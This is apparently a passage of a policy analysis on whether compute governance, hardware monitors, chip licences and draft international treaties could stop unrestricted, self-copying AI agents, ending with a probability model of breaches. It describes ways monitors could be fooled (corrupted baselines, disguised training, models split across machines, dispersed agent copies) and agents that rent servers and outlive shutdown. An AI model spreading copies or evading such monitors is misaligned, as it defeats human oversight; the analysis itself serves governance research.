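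The figures are encouraging, but all the power readings came from a mathematical model rather than a real data centre. The software also identifies training only by its regular schedule, so it wrongly flags other work with a similar schedule.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) ran tests on real hardware, though with only one H200 and a model about 17,000 times smaller than Kimi K3. He clamped a probe to the chip's power supply, recorded the current during permitted work (inference and idling), and had software flag anything that looked different. The software flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second samples that contained forbidden training and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. Kimpson reports that earlier software that learned to recognise training directly was right 97 or 98 per cent of the time, but its detection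 rate fell as low as 43 per cent against some disguises.

His method depends on an honest recording of the permitted work. If the inspectors forget to record something, constant false alarms will usually alert them. But an operator who corrupts the recording might keep the monitor from detecting forbidden work without setting off any alarm.

All this would help enforce a limit on training. It would do much less to stop agents, because AI chips mostly do inference, and a regulator who detects inference on a machine still wouldn't know whether it is running an agent.

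### Telling one model, or one agent, from another

Two models of the same size and design do the same arithmetic on different numbers, so an inspector can hardly tell them apart with a power meter. A monitor with access to the chip's memory could distinguish them by calculating a hash of the weights, a short code that changes if any weight changes, and checking it against a list of approved models. The inspector would learn which model was running, or that it wasn't on the list, without seeing the weights.

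Such a list requires an exact match. If a company trains an open-weight model further on its own documents, the model's hash changes and the company would need a new approval. Ansari reports that this kind of adjustment typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original training compute and is too common for regulators to track. An exception for adjusted models would also allow models whose safeguards somebody had trained away.

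A trustworthy hash also requires a chip that can't misreport what is in its memory. Nvidia's H100 can already sign a statement about the software it is running, but Ansari wrote in April 2026 that this protection did not yet work across several GPUs, and Kimi K3 needs 32 H100s. He judges that using this method to check AI work still needs research. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes "model locking" among the hardware controls in its plan for a global pause on large training runs, but acknowledges that not all of these controls are ready to use.

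Even a perfect list would approve only models, and an agent that does a firm's bookkeeping may run on the same weights as one ordered to survive on its own. The two differ in their instructions and tools, so a monitor would have to read the text going in and out. Even then, the monitor might not be able to tell them apart, since a legitimate agent might also rent servers, copy files and make payments for an IT department.

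Scher and Thiergart consider monitoring inference critical to many possible agreements, but difficult because a monitor must know about all the inference taking place. They suggest preventing a model's weights from leaving a data centre and watching that data centre closely. This could work for a closed model that nobody has stolen, but it is too late for one that anybody can download.

### Records, links, samples and licences

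AI chips could keep records of their own work. The H100 already counts its operations, memory use and traffic with other chips, but the counters are meant for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against someone determined to cheat. One proposed alternative seals the AI chip in a case with a separate "guarantee processor", which would record what the chip did and erase its own secret keys if anyone opened the case. Another spreads 10,000 small security circuits across the chip, which would take up only about half a per cent of an H100's transistors. Reliable records would prove how much work a chip had done, and stored hashes could show which weights it had used, while revealing little else. Ansari found that nobody had yet manufactured either design or tested it against physical attack.

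Power meters can't replace such records. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) concludes that power use puts only a weak limit on hidden computation, because the energy needed for each operation varies and the operator controls much of the variation. Inspectors can tighten the limit by re-running the declared work, but they can't make it exact. One agent on Kimi K3 uses about a fortieth of an H100's arithmetic capacity. In a data centre with 100,000 H100s, that is one part in four million, far too little for inspectors to detect by any such accounting.

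Limiting the links between chips would instead make large training runs impractical. Scher and Thiergart describe 128 chips with fast connections to each other but a very slow connection to everything else. The slow connection can carry text but not the updates that chips exchange in training. A full set of updates for Kimi K3 would be about 5.6 TB at two bytes per parameter, while an agent writing 118 tokens a second produces only about 500 bytes in that second. Inspectors would need to visit the site, but they wouldn't have to see any code or data. Scher and Thiergart think minor changes to existing technology would be enough, and Ansari also rates such external limits as feasible in the near term. But the scheme deliberately allows inference, and 128 H100s could run about forty Kimi K3 agents.

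An inspector can test whether an operator's declarations are true by picking some at random and repeating the calculations. Each declaration states that a certain model produced a certain output from a certain input. If 1 per cent of them were false, 300 checks would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. Even an honest operator's results may not match exactly, because chips round numbers and can add them up in a different order each time. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) warns that a dishonest operator could blame a mismatch on these rounding differences, and aims for a match down to the last bit. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) instead accepts small differences and repeats selected blocks of work inside a trusted execution environment, which would let customers check a company's private model.

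An undeclared agent would not appear in any sample of declared work. To find one, inspectors would need an independent record of what passed through the machines. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway to capture a cluster's traffic, but so far the design is only an outline. Re-running work also requires a computer that both sides trust with the operator's secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

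Licences are the only one of these mechanisms that could stop an agent nobody had found. Each chip would periodically need a new cryptographic licence and would slow down or stop without one. The issuer might learn little more than the chip's identity, and a valid licence doesn't prove anything about what the chip is running unless the issuer checks that before renewing the licence.

In one version Ansari describes, an unlicensed chip drops to 1 per cent of its normal performance. That would ruin a training run, but a patient agent could perhaps tolerate running a hundred times more slowly. A licence meant to stop agents should therefore stop the chip altogether. Intel already sells processor features that customers unlock by licence, but Ansari thinks an off-switch that can withstand a hostile owner still needs research.

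### How ready the mechanisms are

Ansari's taxonomy sorts 20 mechanisms into four levels of readiness. Governments could already use cloud companies' records, rough power monitoring, physical inspections and export controls. Chip registries, customer identity checks and software that verifies a chip's location need more engineering but no fundamental research. Reliable counting on the chip, proof of how a developer trained a model, and hardware off-switches need fundamental research. He considers it speculative that several governments could hold joint cryptographic control over training runs.

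The mechanisms that are ready mostly suit a government supervising companies in its own country. A treaty between rivals would depend on the ones that still need research, and Ansari says mechanisms for governing inference are almost entirely absent from the literature. He cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip controls, and then another four years to get them into enough chips. If work began in January 2027, the controls would be widespread between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. Ansari thinks chip manufacturing might stay concentrated enough to impose them until between 2032 and 2036, so even on his figures they might come too late. The readiness ratings are one author's reading of published work, and companies or intelligence agencies may be further along.

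Scher and Thiergart were more hopeful in November 2024. They wrote that engineers could probably design and test one kind of guarantee processor in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Ansari's April 2026 findings suggest that this work had made little progress by then.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose six layers of checks. They designed each to be capable, if fully developed, of verifying an agreement without the others, so that a cheat would have to defeat several at once. They give no dates, but they expect cheats to be able to get round the technical layers until there has been substantial progress. Their scheme covers projects that use thousands of chips for months. They also consider briefly whether each layer could cope with a small deployment:

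| Layer | How it works | Readiness | Small deployments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips sign records of their own work | Unsolved problems; may mean replacing chips | Might work |
| Network taps | Devices copy traffic between chips | Best versions need redesigned hardware | Might work |
| Physical sensors | Inspectors compare readings with re-run work | Unsolved problems; needs trusted computers | Unlikely |
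| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Ready | Unlikely |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Simple, with precedents | Unlikely |
| National intelligence | Agencies gather their own evidence | In use for other purposes | Unlikely |

The layers that are easiest to set up depend on people, and they fail against a small deployment because it takes very few people to run. Sensors also fail, because a small deployment falls within their margin of error. The first two layers might work because they could confirm that a model's weights stay encrypted except on approved chips.

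### A cloud data centre, a military site and an office

Large cloud data centres are the easiest to monitor because their owners are known, inspectors can visit, and many employees could report a secret training run. An agent renting 32 H100s there would use a tiny share of the power, but it would still have an account that the company could close. The company would have no reason to close it, though, because the agent would look much like any small software business. Requiring customers to declare their models would help only if dangerous agents used models that weren't on the approved list.

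Outsiders could not put inspectors, meters or network taps at a secret military site, because they would not know where it was. To find such sites, Baker and colleagues would rely on spies, informers and the tracking of chips from the factory onward. A big training project has a fair chance of producing an informer because it involves so many people. Baker and colleagues count 287 whom OpenAI credited as contributors to GPT-4. Running a finished model takes a much smaller staff, so an informer is less likely.

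Requiring licences for chips to run would work even at a hidden site, but a state can attack the chips. Ansari argues that this is tolerable because altering thousands of chips one by one would be implausibly expensive. His argument is good for training but weaker for agents, since a state would need to alter only 32 H100s, or eight B300s, to run Kimi K3. An agent at such a site isn't necessarily unrestricted, though, because the government running the agent can still switch it off.

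A single server in an office would be hard to check. It draws too little power to attract attention, it may have only one user, and it isn't rented from a provider who could close the account. It is also far below the scale that Baker and colleagues set for their scheme. They chose that scale partly to keep governments out of smaller businesses and homes, but they admit that a leading model might be dangerous even without large-scale use.

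Extending the checks to offices would produce many more false alarms. Kimpson, Baker and Graham assumed a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent a day when they tested a full day's readings. At that rate, 1,000 large data centres would produce one false alarm a day, and a million small servers would produce 1,000. If sixty of those servers were running dangerous agents and the monitor caught every one, about 94 per cent of that day's alarms would still be false. These figures assume a detector for dangerous agents as accurate as the one for training, which nobody has built.

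Licensed chips could in principle extend control to the office server without anyone inspecting it. However, this would work only with new chips, and the licensing requirement would have to cover gaming cards to stop the smaller agents.

### What distributed computing adds

Developers can spread one training run over many sites. This used to be impractical because chips had to exchange updates constantly, but newer methods need far less communication. According to Ansari, start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across several continents over ordinary internet connections. Kimi K3, by comparison, has 2.8 trillion. The researchers he cites say it is unclear whether the method can keep up with the leading models.

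If it can, a group of medium-sized sites could do work that now requires one conspicuous site. Scher and Thiergart therefore think inspectors may have to monitor even relatively small data centres. Baker and colleagues add that training on thousands of consumer devices would undermine the verification layers that rely on AI chips, although with so many accomplices, an informer would be more likely to expose the scheme.

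Running a model over several distant machines is also possible, but slow. Each machine holds some of the layers and passes its results to the next, so every new token goes through all of them. With ten machines and a delay of 50 milliseconds at each, the model would produce two tokens a second, which is about a sixtieth of the speed in vLLM's test but still as fast as a good typist. No single owner would need a cluster, and each machine would hold only a tenth of the weights, so their hash wouldn't match that of any complete model.

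Agents can also spread more simply, by putting a whole copy on each server and sending messages between the copies. None of the copies has to do much, and a monitor who found one would not necessarily find the others.

Ansari quotes the sceptic Mueller, who says AI compute is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would mean controlling distributed computing in general. This seems right for models that fit on a gaming graphics card, but it is overstated for the largest models, which for now run much better on a few expensive machines.

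### Privacy, trade secrets and the power to switch things off

Monitoring what people type into a model exposes medical questions, legal advice and business plans. AI companies also have to protect their model weights and training methods, which are very valuable to competitors. Governments worry that a foreign monitoring device might be used to spy or to sabotage the data centre.

The usual reply is that inspectors can get an answer without seeing the secret data. Both sides approve a test, and a sealed processor runs it on the data and reveals only "pass" or "fail". Baker and colleagues report that Britain's AI Security Institute has already tried such confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined. For tests on separate machines, they suggest that the inspectors supply and operate the computers while the company controls everything that leaves the room. Both sides would examine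 the designs of any monitoring devices and take some of the devices apart.

These safeguards depend on the hardware being secure. Baker and colleagues describe the security record of such processors as mixed at best. They calculate that if the chips turned out to be insecure, replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

A pass-or-fail test also needs a question that somebody can define in advance, such as whether a model is on a list. Whether an agent is dangerous is too hard to define that way. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI auditors might investigate more freely and then have their memories wiped, which can't be done with human inspectors. Baker and colleagues don't know when AI systems will be reliable enough for this work, and a government would have to trust one AI system to judge another.

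Another objection to off-switches is that whoever issues the licences could shut down another country's industry. Ansari expects states that import their chips to reject an arrangement that gives one government this power. One proposed remedy would require several governments to agree before anyone could disable a chip. Another, from Baker and colleagues, would let a country issue its own licences while outsiders watched. This would protect the country from a foreign shutdown, but nobody else could stop its agents.

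## Whether states could agree on limits and enforce them

Inspectors can visit data centres, and licences can switch off chips, only where governments permit it. The most detailed draft treaty requiring such controls comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and one other author, sets out the treaty article by article, with precedents from arms control.

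The treaty is meant to prevent artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. An agent that sells newsletters to pay for its server is a much smaller problem, and a treaty could prevent superintelligence without stopping agents like this.

### The draft treaty

The rules on training depend on the number of operations:

| Training run | Rule |
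|---|---|
| Up to $10^{22}$ FLOP | No approval needed |
| $10^{22}$ to $10^{24}$ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it on site |
| Over $10^{24}$ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model, over $10^{23}$ FLOP | Prohibited |

The $10^{24}$ limit is a tenth of the level at which the European Union's AI Act adds duties. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models that exceeded the limit. Scher and colleagues set it low because better algorithms will produce more capable models with the same amount of computation, but they describe all their numbers as guesses.

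The treaty would also require owners to put any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents or 1,280 GB of chip memory in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, have very fast connections to each other or work together on one job. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach $10^{22}$ operations and two years to reach $10^{24}$.

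Governments would have 120 days to find these clusters and bring them into declared facilities. They would update their registers every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely. If inspectors couldn't verify what a declared cluster was doing, it would have to be switched off.

Scher and colleagues argue that limiting chips isn't enough because better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given ability, by their estimate to a third each year. A single advance can reduce it even more, as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, did by a factor of about seven. The treaty would therefore ban research that advances general AI or makes violations harder to detect. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, so governments could interview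 them, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Inspectors would also look for unfamiliar methods in the training runs they approve.

The draft would make the United States and China the first members of an executive council, and each could veto the council's decisions. Governments would respond to violations first with diplomacy and economic sanctions, and could then use "other means at their disposal" to disrupt the offending project. The draft's main text does not specify these means, but they could presumably include sabotage or military force.

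### Two other proposals

Al Ramiah and colleagues, one of whom works at the campaign group PauseAI, would rely more on hardware. Their "pause button" combines limits built into chips with a registry, export controls and production quotas. They model it on the nuclear and chemical weapons regimes, in which an international body inspects what states have promised to control. They leave the threshold open and suggest that an expert panel revise it as algorithms improve.

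The physicist Anthony Aguirre compares AI chips to enriched uranium because both are scarce, expensive and hard to produce. His plan, in Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, is the only one of the three to set a numerical cap on how fast a model may run:

| | Scher and colleagues | Al Ramiah and colleagues | Keep the Future Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training limit | $10^{24}$ FLOP | None fixed; $10^{25}$ is an example | $10^{27}$ FLOP |
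| Cluster or speed limit | Monitoring above 16 H100s | None fixed; $10^{20}$ FLOP a second is an example | $10^{20}$ FLOP a second for running a model |
| Main means | Inspectors at declared sites | Limits in chips, registry, quotas | Limits in chips, law, liability |

The cap on running speed would not affect a stray agent. One agent on Kimi K3 uses about $2.5 \times 10^{13}$ operations a second, one four-millionth of the cap. Aguirre set the cap to prevent a runaway superintelligence that needs enormous amounts of computation. His plan also includes chips that need a new licence after a certain amount of use. This could stop a small agent, but only if the rule applied to small clusters, and Aguirre considers it a merit of his plan that it would govern only fairly large ones.

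Scher and colleagues rely on inspectors because they expect chips with suitable locks to take years. Their plan could start earlier than the others, but it would require many more foreign officials inside data centres.

### What sixteen H100s can run

An unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s could not run Kimi K3 as published, because the model's file is 1,561 GB and the memory limit for such clusters is 1,280 GB. K3.1 Pro is the same size. Scher and colleagues included the memory limit to stop people from spreading one training run over many small clusters, so it excludes Kimi K3 more or less by accident.

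The limit also excludes the model only narrowly. Rounding the weights to 3 bits instead of 4 would shrink the file to about 1,170 GB, with some loss of quality. An owner could also split the model between two clusters connected over the internet, though this would violate the treaty because chips that work together on one job count as one cluster. With the delays assumed earlier, the split model could still generate up to ten tokens a second.

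Amazon's Ergo would fit without any workarounds, because its file is 626 GB, about half the limit. It did better than K3.1 Pro on both sets of Amazon's private tasks. A permitted, unmonitored cluster could therefore run one of the best open-weight models of December 2026, though not one as good as the leading closed models. A gaming card running a small Qwen model would be far below the limit.

Even K3.1 Pro could run legally in a declared data centre, because the treaty lets people keep using existing models and its inspectors would be looking for forbidden training.

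Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty wouldn't stop people from using models whose weights are already public. They say governments can't feasibly prevent this, but can stop people from making large changes to those models through further training. Their treaty, like Barnett's own plan, aims to halt training before anyone makes a model that is dangerous just to run, because controlling inference would take more invasive measures.

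Lowering the cluster limit would make enforcement harder. According to the paper, data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find, and those with 10,000 probably are too. It is unclear whether those with 1,000 are, and finding those with fewer than 100 would probably be quite difficult. The limit of 16 is already well below 100. The paper mentions 8 as a possible future limit, which would make Ergo a very tight fit, but smaller models would still run.

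The strategy only works if the treaty comes before the first model that is dangerous to run. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues assumed that existing models were safe enough to leave alone. Within about a year, the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5 to 41.3 per cent. This rise doesn't mean that today's models are catastrophic, but it weakens the assumption.

### Holdout states and hidden chips

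Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too, the next country might need a couple of years. They therefore want almost every state to join and think pressure from the United States and China could achieve this.

The main incentive to join the treaty is access to chips, since states outside it would normally be refused both chips and the machines for making them. The chips those states already had would gradually become obsolete. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could take part without signing, much as it already allows international inspections of its nuclear facilities under an arrangement with the United States.

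This is a strong incentive for a country that wants large data centres, but a weaker one for a country content with the few thousand chips it already has. Such a country could rent servers to anyone who paid in cryptocurrency, including agents, and 32 H100s would be enough to get started. But a government is easier to pressure than an anonymous person with a server, because it has trade and bank accounts to lose.

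A member might also hide chips, most plausibly at a military site. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably locate data centres as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents. If an army hid 1,600 H100s, then at the speeds Scher and colleagues assume, those chips would reach the prohibited $10^{24}$ operations in about a week and $10^{26}$ in two years. They could also run about 500 Kimi K3 agents, though the army could switch those off.

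The treaty lets sensitive sites use more automated monitoring and give foreign inspectors less access. No army is likely to accept a treaty without some such provision, but the provision also gives an army that wants to cheat an obvious place to do it. Scher and colleagues would rely on whistleblowers, spying and "challenge" inspections of suspicious sites, and they admit it is hard to predict how well this would work.

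Deterrence could help prevent large secret projects, since a government would be wasting money on a data centre that it expects its rivals to find and disable. Putting chips in declared places makes the threat more credible, because rivals know where to strike. Small violations are harder to deter, as rivals may never find them and may not want to risk war with a nuclear power over a few racks of chips. The threat also does little to deter a private person from releasing an agent, unless that person's own government can find out who did it.

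### How far the nuclear comparison holds

The best precedent for inspections between rivals is START I, the 1991 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union to reduce their long-range nuclear weapons. They exchanged the locations of their weapons, shared almost all the data that missiles transmitted during test flights, and carried out hundreds of inspections in the first few years. Since two hostile powers accepted this for their most dangerous weapons, inspections of data centres seem possible too.

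The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, is a precedent for continuous monitoring. Scher and colleagues cite more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities worldwide. They also note that governments already watch some private businesses closely. Every commercial nuclear power plant in the United States has two resident inspectors, and American slaughterhouses can't operate without an inspector present.

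One reason to doubt the comparison is that a ban on every unrestricted agent would involve far more hardware and couldn't tolerate the small errors that arms control between two large arsenals can. START I limited each side to 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers, and overlooking one missile would barely have changed the balance of power. The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents in May 2026, enough for 1.25 million clusters of 16. An inspector who overlooked 32 H100s would have missed only about one in 625,000, but those 32 could run Kimi K3.

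Model weights are also harder to control than nuclear weapons because they can be copied. A thief who steals them can make as many copies as there are chips to run them, and the owner may not notice, whereas a stolen nuclear weapon is a single weapon that its owner no longer has. A server in an office is also less suspicious than a hidden stock of uranium, because computer chips have far more ordinary uses.

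Aguirre argues that chips have one advantage over uranium in that manufacturers can build locks into them. The locks could help enforcement a great deal once they exist and can withstand an owner who tries to break them.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, has 191 parties. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed it and acquired them, and North Korea left. Many people consider the treaty a success because there could have been many more nuclear states. Scher and colleagues can't accept four exceptions to an AI agreement, because they believe a single superintelligence anywhere could be as dangerous as a large nuclear war. Someone who worries only about weak stray agents might accept a similar record.

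The 1963 treaty on nuclear tests may be a better guide to small clusters. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but left out underground tests because they were hard to detect. States could agree to limit large data centres, where cheating is easy to see, and leave out small clusters. Such a treaty would restrain training, but most agents could still run on the small clusters.

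Precedents also suggest negotiations would be slow. START I took nine years of intermittent talks. Scher and colleagues say that precedents show a mechanism is feasible, which doesn't guarantee it will work for AI. They propose starting by exchanging information and building up to the full treaty in stages.

### Diplomacy in December 2026

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, but not about limits on computing power. In September they agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the two governments issued nearly identical statements, except that the American one used "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese one used "AI". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*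 (2026) reports that the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release.

Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes an agreement on guardrails but doesn't explain what they are. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* says the leaders promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough. They are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

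China has formally stated its concern about loss of control. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* traces this concern to a safety framework of September 2024, issued under the guidance of the country's internet regulator. The framework says that future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. In May 2026 the regulator and other agencies issued guidelines that require developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour by agents. Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should ensure AI always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). China gave up little by making these statements, and Chinese companies continue to publish some of the most capable open-weight models. Still, the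 detail in the statements suggests that the government has some interest in the problem.

The heads of several leading AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord in September. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* describes the accord as mainly self-regulation.

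The same month, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow down so that safety work can keep up, and said that progress "will still seem fast". On 30 November he published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). In it, he calls for binding laws. He wants regulators to be able to block training or release, and companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one. Anthropic has postponed the main training of its next model from November to January, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

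Amodei doesn't want caps on computing power. He would rather block models that pass certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Scher and colleagues would also prefer to limit ability directly. But they argue that nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before it is trained, and testing it afterwards is too late if thieves have already copied the weights.

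Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reports a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a federal department for AI. The bill remains a proposal. At a summit in Barbados in November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to begin discussing a common framework for managing AI risks, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

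| Step | Does it bind anyone? | Does it limit or monitor computing power? |
|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | It sets no limits | No |
| US–China understanding on military AI | Politically, at most | No |
| China's guidelines on agents | Developers in China, though how strictly is unclear | No |
| White House accord | No | Not directly |
| Anthropic's delay | Only itself, by choice | It postpones one training run |
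| UN call for a framework | No | No |
| US rule on remote access to chips | Yes, suppliers | Yes |

Only the last of these is binding and controls computing power, and it is a measure by one of the two essential parties against the other. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* notes that the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting did not mention AI chips.

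The rule may also make a later treaty harder to enforce. Bessent said that China had ordered few of the H200 chips it was allowed to buy because it was trying to develop its own. He thinks China is many years behind. If it catches up, TSMC and ASML will no longer be the bottleneck that makes new chips easy to count, and any register will depend on Chinese factories admitting inspectors.

### Political objections

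A common objection is that a global regime would give too much power to whoever runs it. Under the draft treaty, two governments would decide who may train advanced AI, and every other country would have to accept their decisions or give up its supply of chips. Each government's veto would stop the other from using the council against it, but the two could still cooperate to protect their joint lead.

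Scher and colleagues acknowledge the risk of authoritarian abuse, but they consider the present course worse. They argue that if a company builds a superintelligence that obeys it, one to ten people could hold unrivalled power. Guterres has a similar worry about today's AI, which he says is moving power from states to a few companies and individuals. Scher and colleagues' argument is persuasive if superintelligence is close and one developer is likely to reach it well before the others. It is much weaker if many competing companies make gradual progress, because then the treaty would concentrate power that might otherwise stay dispersed.

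Others object to the surveillance. Aguirre replies that his plan would affect only a few large companies, and that inspectors could record how much a chip computes without seeing anybody's data. This is a good reply as long as dangerous AI needs a large cluster. But if the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, then to restrain the same ability, a limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to about five after one year, two after two and less than one after three. Scher and colleagues say that monitoring consumer computers might not be possible and would certainly not be morally desirable.

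They propose banning the research that makes smaller clusters more capable, which would mean watching researchers instead of home computers. Far fewer people would be under surveillance, but the surveillance would be more personal, and scientists who had done nothing wrong would have to account for their work. They call research restrictions "normally a bad idea" but defend this one as unavoidable. A government that wanted only to reduce the number of stray agents would find it hard to justify anything so intrusive.

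The third objection is that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers. Amodei, who makes this argument and has an obvious commercial interest in continuing, mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Scher and colleagues reply that people could keep using today's models, and that the treaty allows exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. On authoritarian powers, they reply that China would be a party to the treaty, subject to the same inspections.

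Neither side can settle whether a halt is justified without estimating the danger. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify a halt lasting decades, and most people who accepted that figure would probably agree to delay some cures. The case is weaker for a treaty aimed only at agents like those of 2026, because it would stop the same medical research while anyone with 16 H100s could still run Ergo.

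## Whether one success is enough

An agent running on Ergo in somebody's office might break no rule of the draft treaty, yet the five-premise argument could treat it as the one failure that regulation can't afford. Whether a single success by an agent is enough depends on what counts as success. The word can mean at least three different events:

- A breach: at least one unrestricted instance is running somewhere.
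- A lasting population: a line of agents keeps going because new copies start faster than anyone shuts the old ones down.
- A catastrophe: agents cause harm on the scale of a world war or a severe pandemic.

A breach may not lead to a lasting population of agents, because the agent could run out of money within a week. A lasting population may not lead to a catastrophe either. Even Barnett, who wants strict limits on training, accepts that some self-copying systems might spread widely and still be far from capable of large-scale harm. A catastrophe also doesn't require a breach, since agents on their developer's own machines could do great damage before anyone switched them off.

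The argument often treats a breach as if it were a catastrophe. Its premises about chips and copies show at most that some agents will run and keep running. "Regulation must succeed every time" sounds far more alarming than that, because most readers will assume that a single failure would be a disaster. According to Hyperdimensional, a large part of the AI safety community believes that self-sovereign AI will signal the end of human existence, or at least of human primacy. The essay's writer thinks that such agents are inevitable but that human extinction is unlikely. These two views are consistent only because a breach can happen without a catastrophe.

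### The chance of at least one breach

Suppose that $N$ actors could each let an agent loose this year, whether through theft, carelessness or on purpose, and that each has a probability $p$ of succeeding. Each one fails with probability $1-p$. If the outcomes are independent, they all fail with probability $(1-p)^N$, so the chance of at least one breach is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^N.$$

| Chance for each actor | 10 actors | 100 actors | 1,000 actors |
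|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

Nobody knows the real values of $p$ and $N$, so these figures are only illustrations, but they show how small chances add up. If 100 actors each have a 1 per cent chance of causing a breach, a breach is more likely than not. Halving each actor's chance still leaves a 39 per cent chance of a breach. Cheaper hardware raises the overall chance by adding actors.

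Time has the same effect as extra actors. If a hundred actors each have a 0.5 per cent chance of breaching the controls each year, they have a thousand chances in ten years, which makes a breach 99 per cent likely. But this assumes that the controls never improve. If each actor's chance halved every year, the total chance of a breach would never exceed about 63 per cent.

Better controls can also reduce the number of breaches, which the formula does not measure. The expected number is $Np$. With 1,000 actors, reducing $p$ from 1 to 0.5 per cent cuts the expected number from ten to five, while the chance of at least one breach barely changes. This would halve the problem for someone who worries about how many breaches there are, but seem a wasted effort to anyone who fears even one.

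### Actors who succeed or fail together

The actors' chances of success are probably not independent, because many of them would rely on the same open-weight models and rental companies. In the extreme case, there is a 1 per cent chance that all 100 actors succeed and a 99 per cent chance that none does. Each actor's chance is still 1 per cent and the expected number of breaches is still one, but the chance of at least one breach falls from 63 per cent to 1 per cent.

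A milder case is more realistic. Suppose that in nine years out of ten each actor has a 0.1 per cent chance, and that in the tenth year, perhaps because a much better model has come out, each has a 9.1 per cent chance. The average is again 1 per cent. The chance of at least one breach in any given year is about 19 per cent, but a bad year has about nine breaches on average. Shared causes therefore concentrate breaches in fewer years.

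Differences between actors can raise the risk instead. If one of the hundred is certain to succeed and the other 99 have no chance, the average chance is still 1 per cent, but a breach is certain. Economists call this a weakest-link problem, because the worst-defended point determines the result. The people who have told Hyperdimensional's writer that they mean to release agents probably have a much better chance than the average actor. A government could lower the average by tightening its rules for law-abiding companies and make almost no difference to these people.

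Actors also influence one another. The first person to release an agent might publish instructions that help others do the same, or the release might frighten governments into a crackdown. Neither would change the chance of a first breach, but either could greatly change how many follow.

### The unilateralist's curse

An actor in this model does not have to be malicious. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes people who all want to do good but disagree about whether some action would help. If any one of them can act alone, the action will be taken if the most optimistic person thinks it would help, even if everyone else disagrees.

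In their model, each person's estimate of the action's value is the true value plus a random error. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the true value is −1, so that the action would do harm, any one person has about a 16 per cent chance of wrongly judging it beneficial. With four people, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50 per cent, and with ten it is 82 per cent, even if none of them is selfish or biased.

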